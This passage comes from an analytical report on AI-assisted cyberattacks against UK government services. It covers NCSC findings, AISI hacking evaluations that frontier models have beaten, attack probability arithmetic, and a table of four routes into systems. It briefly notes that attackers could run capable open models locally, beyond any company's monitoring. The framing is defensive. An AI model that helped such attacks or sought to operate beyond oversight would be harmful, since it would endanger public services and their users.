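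On 24 November, two days before DWP detected the attack, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to better models from illicit resellers. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

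This is reassuring for an organisation that already follows good practice, but less so for the government, whose own reviewers had found basic controls weak across departments. The NCSC could also describe only attacks that somebody had noticed, and the most sophisticated ones are the most likely to be missed.

More frequent attacks can do more damage even if each one is no better than before. Suppose the fishing licence site stops 99.5% of attacks. The chance that at least one succeeds in a month is about 5% with ten attacks and about 39% with 100. This assumes that every attack has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. That is too pessimistic for many attacks, since a patched flaw stays patched however often somebody tries it. It is more realistic for fake emails to staff, because each one is another chance for somebody to make a mistake.

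Agents can keep trying attacks with little effort, which also leaves less time for repairs. A person who attacks websites for a living has to choose targets, and might never try a fishing licence site. An agent can try the same new flaw on thousands of sites overnight, so small sites can no longer rely on being overlooked.

The best models had improved a great deal since the spring, when Mythos finished The Last Ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* that AISI has since built a harder range, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have already beaten it. AISI had run short of hard self-contained tasks by May, and it is now also short of hard tests that cover whole networks.

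If the NCSC's description is right, most attackers were not yet using models of this quality. AISI found in July that downloadable models were about seven months behind at breaking into networks. If that gap holds, attackers could have a free model as good at this as GPT-6 by about the middle of 2027. They could run it on their own machines, where no company could watch them or cut them off.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expected the UK to face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. Pylas reports that Horne was worried about weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. Government departments have many such weaknesses, including some in the 63 legacy systems they rated red.

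### Four ways into a system

An attacker can get into a government service through its own code, third-party software, unsafe settings or a stolen login. The autumn's events involved several of these, and searching a department's own code helps more with some than with others.

| Way in | Example | What a search of the department's code can do |
|---|---|---|
| First-party code, written by or for the department | The access-control gaps that Lojo mentions | Find many of the flaws directly |
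| Third-party components | The PHP flaws | List the components and flag known vulnerabilities, but not find new ones unless it also covers the components' code |
| Configuration | A database that accepts connections from anywhere (invented) | Find unsafe settings only if the repository contains them |
| Stolen credentials | The Planning Inspectorate's Microsoft credential | Find credentials left in code, but not those stolen from staff |

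The attack on DWP is missing from the table because the government has not said which of these the attackers used. They may have used more than one.

GDS had made a related argument in May in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It wrote that the risk to live services came mainly from how teams design, build and configure them, maintain components and control access, and less from whether outsiders could read the code. GDS was defending open code, but if it was right, a code search also leaves much of the risk untouched. GDS accepted that many serious vulnerabilities are mistakes in a program's logic, and the models seem to help most with these.

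The four routes of attack are often connected, so closing one can help close another. The flaw that GC3 described, a mistake in a workflow, could have given an intruder the workflow's credentials. In the attack on Trivy, a third-party component stole credentials from the projects that used it. A department that repairs its own code therefore gives attackers fewer chances to steal logins, but those repairs don't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website.

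Some of the best defences work even when nobody has found the flaw. If the Planning Inspectorate had set its credential to expire after 90 days, the copy that went unnoticed on GitHub for 18 months would have been useless for about 15 of them.
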